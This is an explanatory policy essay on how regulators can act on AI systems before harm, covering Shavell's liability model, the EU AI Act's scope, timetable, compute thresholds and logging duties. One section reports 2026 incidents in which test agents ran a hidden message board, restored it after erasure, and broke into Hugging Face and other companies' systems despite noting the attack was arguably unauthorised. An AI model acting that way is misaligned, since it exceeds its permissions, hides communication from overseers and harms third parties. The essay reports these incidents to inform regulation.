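# How regulators can act before AI systems cause harm: audits, logs, access and powers to intervene

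## What a regulator needs in order to act before harm

A government can regulate a dangerous activity *ex ante*, by setting duties and using powers on the basis of risk before anyone is harmed, or *ex post*, by making whoever caused harm pay fines or damages. Most dangerous trades are subject to both, but the right mixture for artificial intelligence (AI) is still in dispute. The European Union leaned towards *ex ante* regulation with the AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024.

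Fire safety shows how inspection differs from a damages claim. An inspector who finds a chain across a nightclub's emergency exit can forbid the owner to open until it is removed. The inspector can do this before there is a fire or a victim, because a rule about exits and a look at the door are enough. A damages claim follows a fire, when the family of a guest who could not get out goes to court, proves what happened and collects money from the owner. This is too late for the guest, but it helps prevent other deaths because owners who expect to pay for a fire will take the chains off their own doors. The case for leaving a danger to the courts therefore depends largely on how strong that expectation is.

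### When the prospect of paying is too weak

The standard account is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the Harvard law professor Steven Shavell. He compared liability and regulation on four points: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay in full for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run.

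Liability often makes better use of knowledge than regulation does. A company that must pay for its accidents will use what it knows about its own operations to guard against them, while a regulator has to write one rule for many companies it cannot tell apart. Liability is often cheaper too, because courts have work only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid even when none does. Court cases are still expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. The other two considerations favour regulation. Firms can often cause more damage than they can pay for, and victims may not know who harmed them, or that anyone did. Shavell concluded in 1984 that the law, viewed broadly, already follows this pattern: liability handles ordinary accidents, and regulators directly constrain serious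 hazards to health and the environment.

The reasoning fits into a line of algebra, which Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, set out. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. Society does best when the firm picks the *x* that makes *x + p(x)h* as small as possible. A firm that answers only to the courts minimises something else:

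*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *y* is the firm's assets and *q* is the chance that somebody sues after an accident. The formula uses *min(h, y)*, the smaller of the harm and the assets, because nobody can collect more than the firm has.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm owns €200 million and an accident would do €1 billion of harm. A precaution costing €5 million a year would cut the yearly probability of the accident from 2% to 1%. Assume that victims always sue.

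| Yearly cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To society (precaution plus expected harm) | €20 million | €5 million + €10 million = €15 million |
| To the firm (precaution plus expected damages) | €4 million | €5 million + €2 million = €7 million |

The precaution costs €5 million and prevents €10 million in harm, but it saves the firm only €2 million in damages. The firm therefore skips it, without malice or miscalculation, so liability alone fails here. The chance that victims won't sue has the same effect as a firm being unable to pay. Even a firm with €1 billion would skip the precaution if victims sued less than half the time. Courts can correct for missing lawsuits by raising damages, for example by doubling the award if one victim in two sues, but this doesn't help when a firm cannot pay even the single award.

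One remedy keeps the liability and adds compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines it for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. In the example, an insurer that covered the whole €1 billion and charged exactly the expected loss would charge the firm €20 million a year without the precaution and €10 million with it. The discount is twice the cost of the precaution. The law would have to require the policy because the firm's own expected bill is only €4 million, so it would never buy the policy voluntarily. The insurer can offer the discount only if it can see whether the firm takes the precaution. Shavell points out that where insurers cannot observe care, full cover gives the insured firm little reason to take it.

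The other remedy is a rule that requires the precaution and fines the firm for skipping it, whether or not an accident follows. Suppose the fine is €15 million. Skipping the precaution gains the firm €3 million a year (the €5 million it does not spend, less €2 million in extra expected damages), so the expected fine exceeds that gain once the chance of getting caught passes 20%. A firm with €200 million can pay €15 million, so its limited assets no longer weaken the incentive. But the fine deters the firm only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%, and a regulator who cannot find out whether the firm took the precaution is no better off than the courts were.

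In Shavell's model, a regulator who cannot tell firms apart sets a single standard based on the average risk, so safer firms take too much care and more dangerous firms take too little. Shavell therefore found that combining regulation with liability is generally best. Regulation sets a minimum standard for every firm, and liability pushes the riskier firms to exceed it. The minimum can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone. The exception is a market where liability adds no incentive because firms have so little to lose, or lawsuits are so rare, that no firm would exceed the minimum.

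How far this applies to AI is disputed. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) collects legal scholars' arguments for acting early. One is that AI harms, like privacy and public-health harms, can stay latent for a long time, which makes them a poor fit for lawsuits. Another is that difficulty controlling a system once it is built does not make its development harder to regulate. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even a sophisticated list of risks will miss harms that appear only in use, because AI systems behave in unpredicted ways, change as their data change, and perform differently across settings. On this view, the law has neglected ex post measures. The EU has revised its product liability directive but never adopted a separate one proposed for AI.

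The objection is a good one against a regime that acts only before release. It has less force against a regulator who keeps monitoring a system after release and can still act before it causes harm. A system may run for months before the first injury, and a warning sign in that period is evidence that no forecast could have supplied. Some harms will still occur, and the courts remain necessary for those, as the joint-use result suggests.

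### Seven links

The fire inspector could close the club because a law already covered nightclubs, and the inspector had a right to enter, a rule to judge the door by, and the power to keep the club closed. To act in the same way on an AI system, a regulator needs seven things.

1. The law covers the system, and its duties begin early enough to matter.
2. The developer keeps records of how it built and tested the system and of what the system does in use.
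3. The regulator, or an auditor, has access to those records and to the system itself.
4. Someone independent of the developer checks the developer's claims.
5. An assessment against the legal requirements takes place before sale.
6. The authority has ways to detect a dangerous system that is already in use.
7. The authority can order the company to stop.

If any one of these requirements is missing, the others lose most of their use. If the law does not cover a system, the developer has no duty to provide records, even to an inspector investigating a complaint. If the law covers the system but the developer kept no logs, the inspector has a right of access but nothing to examine. Outside auditors who cannot see the records have to rely on the developer's marketing material. Even officials with access have only the developer's account of its own tests unless someone checks the system independently.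 An authority won't use its power to withdraw a system if nobody notices that the system has gone wrong, and without that power it can document an accident but not prevent it. A regime could perhaps most nearly do without assessment before sale, since an inspector can still catch a bad system later, but the first customers would then be exposed to faults that nobody had tested for.

Legislators also have to put the links in place in a workable order, which the EU found out with its own law.

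### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer AI systems or models in the EU. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as essentially product-safety law. It treats an AI system roughly as older laws treat a toy or a medical device, which the maker must make safe before selling. Most duties fall on the provider, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work, has lighter duties.

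The Act's rules get stricter as the risk rises. It bans a few practices outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. High-risk systems, the next tier, fall into two groups. The first is AI that is a safety component of a product already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, detecting exam fraud or predicting crime. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure. They must also put the system through a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the requirements before it is sold. Systems in a third tier carry only transparency duties, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine.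 The Act places no new requirements on other systems.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such rules, and the EU added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act classes the most capable models as posing systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among the dangers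 the Commission has in mind.

These duties are broad, and a provider may reasonably wonder what counts as an adequate evaluation. For general-purpose models the answer comes from a Code of Practice, a voluntary document whose drafting the Commission's AI Office organises with providers and outside experts. A provider that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance until a European standard exists. A provider that declines must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting the same duties, so signing is optional and the duties are not. The Code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, a technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, which gives anyone who follows it a presumption of having met the law. The amendments of July 2026 also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. (A second code, on labelling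 AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories and deals with a different duty.)

Supervision follows the same division between models and systems. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, alone supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises most AI systems developed by the same corporate group as their underlying model, and AI built into the very largest online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, supervise most other systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's institutions.

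Companies can be fined for breaching a duty even if no one has been harmed. For most duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, it is €35 million or 7%, again whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case.

### The timetable after the July 2026 amendment

The EU planned from the start to bring the Act in by stages, with the main high-risk rules due on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force and postponed those rules. The current dates below are taken from the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the Commission's notice on enforcement.

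| Date | What begins or falls due |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance by general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
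| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

Providers of new models had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They will start sixteen months later than planned for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems.

In the law's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, the European Union attributed the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. It said that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs by more than the date was worth. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a research briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), also cites a shortage of conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that carry out third-party checks. A company cannot easily show that it meets a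 requirement when the standard is unfinished or no assessor has been appointed.

That does not settle whether the delay was justified. The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, so no such assessment weighed the savings against the harm the rules might have prevented in the meantime. The estimate therefore covers only half of Shavell's calculation. According to Niestadt, industry groups broadly welcomed the postponement, and some telecoms companies wanted a longer one, while the consumer organisation BEUC objected to it. The Commission had first proposed that the rules start when standards were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible start. The final law fixed the dates instead, so everyone at least knows when the rules will start.

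A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A provider that has sold even one copy of a type and model by then may keep selling identical copies without certification. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change. Software usually changes often, so the scope of the exemption will depend heavily on which updates count as significant.

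### A hiring tool and an agent

Two imaginary products show how differently these rules can apply. The first is a CV-screening system that a software company sells to employers. It ranks their applicants, and no person reads the applications near the bottom. The software company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. Annex III lists hiring as a high-risk use, so the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027, and a national authority will normally enforce them. Until then, the company is subject only to existing law, such as discrimination and data protection law.

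Suppose the system marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. Each of them loses a chance at one job and receives a polite refusal. The pattern shows up only in records of thousands of rankings, and applicants cannot see even their own, so hardly anyone sues. In Shavell's terms, *q* (the probability of a suit) is close to zero, and it would stay there however rich the company was.

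The second product is a frontier model that acts as an agent. Its developer trained a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class and sells access to a version that carries out tasks by itself. It writes and runs code, uses websites, and sends messages from the customer's accounts. A customer might ask it to tidy up a database and come back hours later to see what it did. Here somebody would certainly sue after a disaster, but the weak term is *min(h, y)*, because an agent that breaks into other companies' systems, or helps someone else do so, could cause losses beyond what even a large developer can pay.

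The law's duties for models already apply to this developer, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Because the same company makes the model and the agent, the AI Office would ordinarily supervise both. If an unrelated firm bought access to the model and built its own agent, the AI Office would still supervise the model, but a national authority would usually supervise the agent. Each would then hold only part of the evidence about what went wrong.

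## Deciding which systems are covered and when duties begin

The AI Act covers the CV-screening system because of what employers use it for, and the agent's model because of how much computation its developer used to train it. A legislator could also decide coverage by the developer's size or by what a model can do when tested. Each of these four criteria leaves out some dangerous systems, and companies can adjust their products or their accounts to avoid being covered.

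### Use, computation, size and capability

A list of uses such as Annex III covers software where people have something to lose, as in hiring, without anyone having to decide how dangerous AI is in general. But the list misses any use its drafters did not think of, and it suits general-purpose agents badly, since the same agent may tidy a database one day and sort job applications the next. Providers can also game the list, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions and sales material. The software company could therefore market its CV screener as a general document sorter. The law would still cover an employer who then used it to rank applicants, but the employer would take on the provider's duties without being able to see how the product works.

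For general-purpose models, the Act relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, above which a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for ability, but chose it because providers can work it out fairly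 easily.

Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main training run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the upper threshold. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

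As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed compute threshold unless the Commission uses its power to change it. Changes made after the original training are harder to deal with. Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Yet *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), describes institutions whose fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set) quickly changed what a model could do with far less than a third of the original compute. The test can also exclude very large modifications. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, another company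 could use almost 10²⁵ to modify it, nearly enough to train a systemic-risk model from scratch, and still not count as a provider.

A developer can try to avoid the threshold by stopping training just short of it. Splitting a long training run into stages should not work, because the Act counts cumulative compute and the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model.

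California and New York include the developer's revenue among their thresholds. Officials can check revenue in a company's accounts, and the test spares universities and start-ups. But it also misses small teams that turn a freely downloadable model into a hacking tool. A large group could also avoid the threshold by placing its research in a subsidiary with no sales, unless the law counts the whole group's revenue. Research spending would be a better measure for a laboratory that has raised billions and sells little, though companies have some freedom to decide which costs count as research.

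Tested capability is closest to what legislators worry about, and it is the AI Act's formal criterion. The systemic-risk class consists of models with "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the compute figure only creates a presumption that a model belongs to it. A capability test can catch a small model with a dangerous skill. However, the Act's threshold is relative, and the Commission expects it to rise as the best models improve. A model that can break into a company's network in 2026 will still be able to do so when it is no longer among the most advanced, so a fixed list of dangerous abilities would be safer. Capability tests also show only what the testers manage to draw out, which gives a developer who wants to stay below a threshold a reason to test half-heartedly.

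Before training, nobody knows what a model will be able to do or what customers will use it for, so a duty that has to start before training can depend only on planned compute or on who the developer is.

### Regulating the company

One argument for placing duties on the developing company rather than on each model is that many of the precautions that matter before release are company-wide, such as how it isolates its tests, who watches the alarms and who may stop a training run. Their strengths and weaknesses affect every model the company develops. Duties tied to a model also require someone to decide where one model ends and the next begins, which the Commission admits is difficult when developers merge models or train one on the output of another. Under such duties, a company could retire a model that caused trouble and carry on with its successor, whereas a duty on the company would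 cover the successor too.

Critics can reply that a firm's size is a poor guide to danger. A large firm with modest models would have duties that bring little benefit, while a small firm with a dangerous model would have none. Customers who build on a developer's model also need to know how that particular model behaves, and a certificate of good management at the developer doesn't provide that information. The duties could also produce only paperwork, because a company can write an excellent safety procedure and ignore it.

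These are good reasons to keep duties tied to models, but they aren't reasons against placing duties on companies as well. A rule on how a laboratory contains its experiments makes most sense applied to the company, and a rule on what a model must withstand before sale makes most sense applied to the model.

### The moment at which duties start

Duties could begin when a developer trains a model, tests it, uses it in-house or releases it. Release is the easiest moment to identify, and starting there leaves researchers free of these duties until then. But a developer can use a model in-house long before releasing it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Starting at training would cover all the later stages, but officials would have to supervise many projects that come to nothing.

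Duties under the AI Act begin when a system is placed on the market or put into service. Placing on the market must happen in the course of a commercial activity, though a free release can count. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use by a customer, or for the provider's own use in the EU. The article on the Act's scope uses both phrases for AI systems but only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service.

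The Commission nevertheless holds that systemic-risk duties begin much earlier. It relies on a recital under which providers must manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle. Its guidelines define the lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities, and including all later development by the same provider. But the Commission's FAQ, *Scope and objectives*, lists research, development and prototyping before release among the Act's exemptions.

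For a model that reaches the market, the two positions fit together reasonably well. The provider must manage the model's risks from the first training run, and the exemption protects experiments that never become a product. The difficulty arises with a powerful model that a company never means to sell, because a developer that never places its model on the market may not count as a provider. Its duties would then depend on a business decision made months later, and it could avoid them by keeping its best model off the market.

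The European Commission's guidelines narrow this gap a little by counting in-house use as "placing on the market" if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examines whether the Act covers AI that a developer uses only internally. Pistillo calls the question open but finds several arguments that it does. "Putting into service" includes a provider's own use, so an American developer that lets staff in a European office use an in-house system could qualify. The same use could make the company a deployer. "Placing on the market" might also include use in the developer's own business, though Pistillo doubts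 that this is the phrase's natural meaning. The Act also covers systems outside the EU if someone uses their output inside it, which could include research results that an in-house AI produces in California and the company shares with colleagues in Europe.

One objection is that the Act covers models, unlike systems, only when a provider places them on the market. Pistillo answers that, under another recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. A bare model can do little without tools and permissions, so most useful in-house deployments would meet this condition. He adds that the opposite reading would cover weaker in-house AI and exempt the strongest. However, the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect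 people's rights.

Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly because it contains the word "sole". He borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, to separate science from product work based on the scale and purpose of the research. By that analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw is science, while making the training of commercial models more efficient is product work. He concedes that the line is blurred. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science despite its enormous scale, and a laboratory's general discoveries may well end up in its next product. Scientific research also has a broad meaning in the EU's data protection law, where it includes privately funded work.

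Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act would probably not cover a model that is still in training or testing and not yet in use. He takes Article 2(8) to exempt the period before any deployment, inside or outside the company.

### The test-environment incidents of summer 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed. The models worked as agents on separate tasks in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, many of which had no internet access. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents on an internal server meant for distributing software, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same server. One OpenAI team noticed signs of both in late May, but the managers who handled a server outage in early July did not know that agents had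 been using the server as a message board. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents had restored both the board and their route to the internet.

The tests measured how well models could break into software. OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. One test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers on other companies' computers.

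On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Over the next two days agents broke into the platform's servers. In some of their written reasoning, they noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but they continued. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July. The company made the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later and disclosed its part on 21 July.

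The model mainly responsible was available only to OpenAI's staff. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a commercial product, repeated one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public data set.

Other developers reported similar incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. By September Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. It judged that a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet while the models' instructions described a simulation. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, treating them as part of the exercise. Meta also reported that one of its models had broken into real systems before release.

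The OpenAI dates show what each possible starting point would have covered. A duty that began at release would never have applied to the main model. A duty that began at internal use might not have applied either, since OpenAI was still training and testing it. A duty that began with the cybersecurity tests would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, but not the first message or the first unauthorised connection to the internet. Both came during training and were warnings that OpenAI could have acted on weeks earlier.

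### Whether the AI Office can act on an unreleased model

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission says it needs no new law. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had already said in June that the Act covers agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must manage a model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading suits the purpose of the rules. The Act requires notice of a large model before training is complete, which would be strange if the model's risks did not matter until release.

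Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the powers exist. He told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, evaluate them, require mitigation, and restrict or recall dangerous ones. He thinks the Office lacks political backing, money and expertise. He would leave research legal and use clearer rules and deterrent fines against irresponsible companies. However, he refers to recalling models "placed on the EU market", which is the condition in dispute.

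Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on how the powers apply to models in testing. He notes that the Act is built around market release and entry into service, and a model that escapes from a test has gone through neither. He compares this with the EU's product liability law, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it should be enough that an AI developer did not want the incident, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one. The second question is surely more useful for acting before harm, because an official can ask it while the test environment is still intact.

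Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, is more concerned with whether the powers would work. He considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but providers can say they have fixed the problem or switched to another model. He would instead check whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept the promises they made by signing the Code of Practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also wants regulators to specify what they can demand, perhaps including a ban on internet access until a developer has solved its safety problems. For an unreleased model, such a ban would be more useful than a recall, because the model is not yet on the market.

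The Act's text supports Gori's position on the model that OpenAI kept in-house. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes testing in real-world conditions from the research exemption. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, and an agent that escapes a sealed test fits that definition poorly.

The Commission has a better case on GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model reaches the market, so if OpenAI already offered that model in the EU in July, the exemption no longer applied to its tests. The Act also requires providers to protect the infrastructure of their systemic-risk models. If models on sale in the EU shared the systems that the agents broke into, the Commission could pursue OpenAI for failing to protect those systems without deciding whether the Act covers the research model.

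The Commission may soon have to decide which argument to rely on. In October the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

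### A drafting that would close the gap

Legislators could delete the exemption for work before release, but that would bring every prototype and student project that falls into a regulated category under the Act. They could write Pistillo's reading into the law, which would settle the status of in-house use and still leave out training and testing. A narrower amendment would work better:

*A company that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU must assess, contain, monitor and secure every model it trains with more than 10²⁵ operations, and must report serious incidents involving it, from the start of the large pre-training run and whether or not it plans to release the model.*

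The amendment would also have to state that the research exemptions do not override this duty. It combines the two triggers available before training, compute and the developer's identity, and gives the EU a connection to companies based elsewhere. Documentation for customers, the copyright policy and the summary of training content could wait until release, since they serve people outside the laboratory.

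The proposed threshold would barely restrict universities for now. The European Commission's examples of models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, one hundredth of the threshold, came from academic groups and non-profit researchers. Researchers who study or lightly modify a large model that someone else trained would not be covered either. But computation is getting cheaper, so the Commission would have to raise the threshold before ordinary academic work reached it.

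The burden would fall mainly on research inside the largest companies, including safety research. They would have to tell a regulator about secret projects, and some experiments would wait for a secure environment. A badly written duty could do more damage if it required testers to keep a model's safeguards on, because they often have to switch them off to learn what the model can do. The law should therefore regulate how experiments are contained and leave researchers free to choose what they do within those limits. For models of this size, the burden seems reasonable, given that an experiment in July took place on Hugging Face's servers without the company's consent.

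The amendment would still miss dangerous models trained with less computation, and the Commission would need to use its power of designation to cover them. A laboratory that offers no systemic-risk model in the EU would also remain largely out of reach, however large the model it was training.

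## Requiring logs and technical documentation

Officials can inspect only what a company has kept, even if they have the right to inspect its laboratory from the first training run. A log is a list of events that a system records as it runs, such as the rankings it produced or the emails it sent. Technical documentation is the developers' account of how they built and tested the system. Investigators usually need the log to see what the system did and the documentation to see what its developers knew about it.

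### Reconstructing a decision

Suppose a woman complains that the CV-screening system rejected her because she had taken parental leave. An investigator who has her CV as the system received it, and the exact version of the model that ranked it, can run the ranking again with the gap removed. If her score rises sharply, she was probably right. This works only if the company kept the model itself and not just its version number in a log. Some models also make choices partly at random, so repeating a ranking exactly requires the random seed (the starting number that fixes those choices). *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing harm to individual agents in a group, therefore has fields for both the seed and a fingerprint of the model.

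An agent leaves more to reconstruct, because it acts on other computers and with other people's permissions.

| Record | CV-screening system | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | Ranking model and its settings | Model, its instructions and the versions of its tools |
| Input | The CV and the employer's criteria | The customer's request and everything the agent read |
| Output | Score and rank | Messages, code and commands |
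| Tools called | Usually none | Each tool, with details such as an email's recipient |
| Permissions | Who may overrule the ranking | Which accounts and files the agent could use |
| Human approval | Whether a recruiter read the CV | Who approved which action, and whether it was beforehand |
| Time | When the system ranked the CV | When each step happened, in order |

An agent's written reasoning is worth keeping too, as the OpenAI agents' notes on the Hugging Face attack showed. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their results. Investigators should therefore be able to work from logged actions alone.

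Firms can easily keep poor records of human approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, three separate records agree. The firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, logged an employee's approval of that attachment for that recipient at 10:02:11. The agent logged sending the email three seconds later, and the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, logged the delivery one second after that. For another email, sent to a press address, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window, but the authorisation server has no record of an approval. This email broke the firm's policy, and an auditor with only the agent's log could have mistaken the confirmation for an approval. Neither the server's record of an approval nor the agent's record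 of a confirmation shows whether the employee understood what the agent was about to send.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or may have changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The provider has to work out which events are relevant to these purposes. As Zhao points out, the Article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

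The Act specifies in detail what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, for example by their faces. These logs must include at least the start and end times of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This information would help an investigator trace a wrongful arrest. It would be less helpful for measuring how often the system failed to recognise someone, because the minimum includes input data only for matches. The minimum also omits the software version.

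Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, but each has to keep only the logs under its own control. If the software company runs the CV screener on its own servers, an employer may control no logs, and if employers run it themselves, the software company may have none. Six months is also rather short for hiring, because an authority that becomes suspicious in month eight may find that the first two months of rankings are gone.

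The technical documentation lasts much longer. Article 11 requires the provider to write it before sale, keep it up to date and use it to demonstrate that the system meets the legal requirements. Annex IV requires it to cover the system's purpose and versions, the main design choices, the origin of the training data, and the arrangements for human oversight and risk management, and to include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 18 requires providers to keep the file available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, and member states must decide what happens to it if the provider goes bankrupt. An investigator in the second year might therefore have a full account of how the company designed the CV screener but no record of how it ranked anyone in its first year.

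The rules on sharing documentation have a loophole. An employer who turns a document sorter into a CV screener becomes the screener's provider. The company that made the sorter must normally give the employer enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known failures and provide technical access. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that the sorter must not be turned into a high-risk system. A sentence in the sales contract can therefore leave the employer responsible for a technical file it cannot write.

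Providers of general-purpose models have separate documentation duties under Article 53. They must describe the model's design, training, data and energy use for the authorities, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also cover evaluations and adversarial testing. These duties do not require a log of what the model does in use, and the logging requirement in Article 12 applies only to high-risk systems. The developer of the agent must therefore document its model but has no general duty under the Act to record what the agent does. It must document serious incidents, which is difficult without logs, but the Act does not specify any logs for this purpose.

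This omission seems serious because an agent can do damage in any line of work. Legislators could require logs for any system that can send messages, run code or spend money without a person approving each step, even if its use is not listed in Annex III.

### Standards for logging

Providers are supposed to learn which events to log from a harmonised standard. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures they then adopted to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would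 finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its first vote could skip the second. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had been published.

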